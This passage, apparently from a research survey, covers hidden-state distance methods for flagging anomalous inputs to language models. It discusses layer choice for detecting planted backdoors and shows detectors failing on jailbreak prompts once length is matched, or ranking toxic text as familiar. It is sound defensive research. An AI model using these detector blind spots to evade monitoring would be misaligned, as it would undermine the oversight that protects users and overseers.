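Here $\bar z$ is the average list over the ordinary texts, and $P$ is the inverse of their covariance matrix after Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. This matrix includes correlations between layers because it has only one row per layer. If two layers have a correlation of 0.8, a text with scores of 1.5 and 1.5 has a distance of about 1.6, as does one with −1.5 and −1.5, while a text with 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 4.7. $D$ therefore increases for unusually small changes as well as unusually large ones. With a sum of the scores, small changes would make a text look more familiar.

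To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each of the 200 texts in turn, refit the shrunken covariance on the other 199 and score the omitted text. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed. This avoids the problem with reusing a reference set, where each text influences the covariance used to score it. However, each text still contributes to the first-stage means and standard deviations, so a smaller bias remains.

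The most informative layers differed between models. For backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training, the signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen2.5, and the late layers of Gemma-2. A layer chosen on one decoder may therefore be a poor choice for another, even for the same type of anomaly. Min and colleagues use all layers for this reason.

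### Traces that rank unfamiliar texts as familiar

Features can differ between familiar and unfamiliar texts without yielding a useful distance for telling them apart. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested this with nine features of how hidden states develop across layers, mainly in Qwen3-0.6B. Four describe changes of direction between adjacent layers. The others include how the variation between tokens changes with depth and how the outputs of a layer's two main parts compare. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of these nine numbers from their average over 200 to 250 in-distribution texts.

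Saghir first checked how much of the apparent detection came from text length. He sorted texts into groups of similar length and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each group. The table compares the nine-feature distance with an adaptation of D²HScore, which measures the spread of token vectors and their drift between layers.

| OOD texts | D²HScore, all texts | D²HScore, matched length | Nine features, all texts | Nine features, matched length |
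|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

The adapted D²HScore appears to detect jailbreak prompts and spam well, but it is close to chance among texts of similar length. Length may not explain the whole drop, because matching texts by length also changes which texts remain in the test. Only 30% of the spam data remained after matching in the test of the nine-feature distance. MILTOOD-C does not include a length-matched test, although pairs such as SST-2 and IMDB differ greatly in length.

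The nine-feature distance has an AUROC below 0.5 for toxic messages and hate speech, so it tends to rank them as more familiar than ordinary texts. The features do contain useful information. On fresh, length-matched hate speech data, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the nine features, while the distance reached 0.444.

To find the cause, Saghir split the average squared distance of a group of texts into two parts:

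$$\mathbb{E}[d] = (\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(PC) .$$

The first part is the squared distance from the group's centre $\nu$ to the ID mean $\mu$. The second measures the group's spread, where $C$ is the group's covariance and $P$ is the inverse of the ID covariance, slightly adjusted for stability. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for ID texts, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for OOD texts. The average squared distance to the ID mean is 1 for ID texts but only $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ for OOD texts, even though their centre is different.

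Toxic messages and hate speech had this pattern, with centres farther from the ID mean but less spread than ordinary texts. When Saghir gave the hate speech features the same spread as the ID features, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. The same adjustment lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam's wider spread had been helping the detector. The adjustment can't be used in practice, since it requires knowing which texts are OOD.

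The reversal occurs across models and outside toxic language. Across five models and the four tasks, the AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 in 19 of 20 comparisons. In a separate test with ordinary tweets as ID and ironic tweets as OOD, the distance had an AUROC of 0.435, and a nearest-neighbour distance also ranked the two groups backwards. But none of ten earlier evaluations on other data showed a clear reversal, with five above chance and five inconclusive. Reversal seems most likely when the OOD texts form a narrow group within a varied source, and we can't tell from ID texts alone whether future OOD texts will do so.
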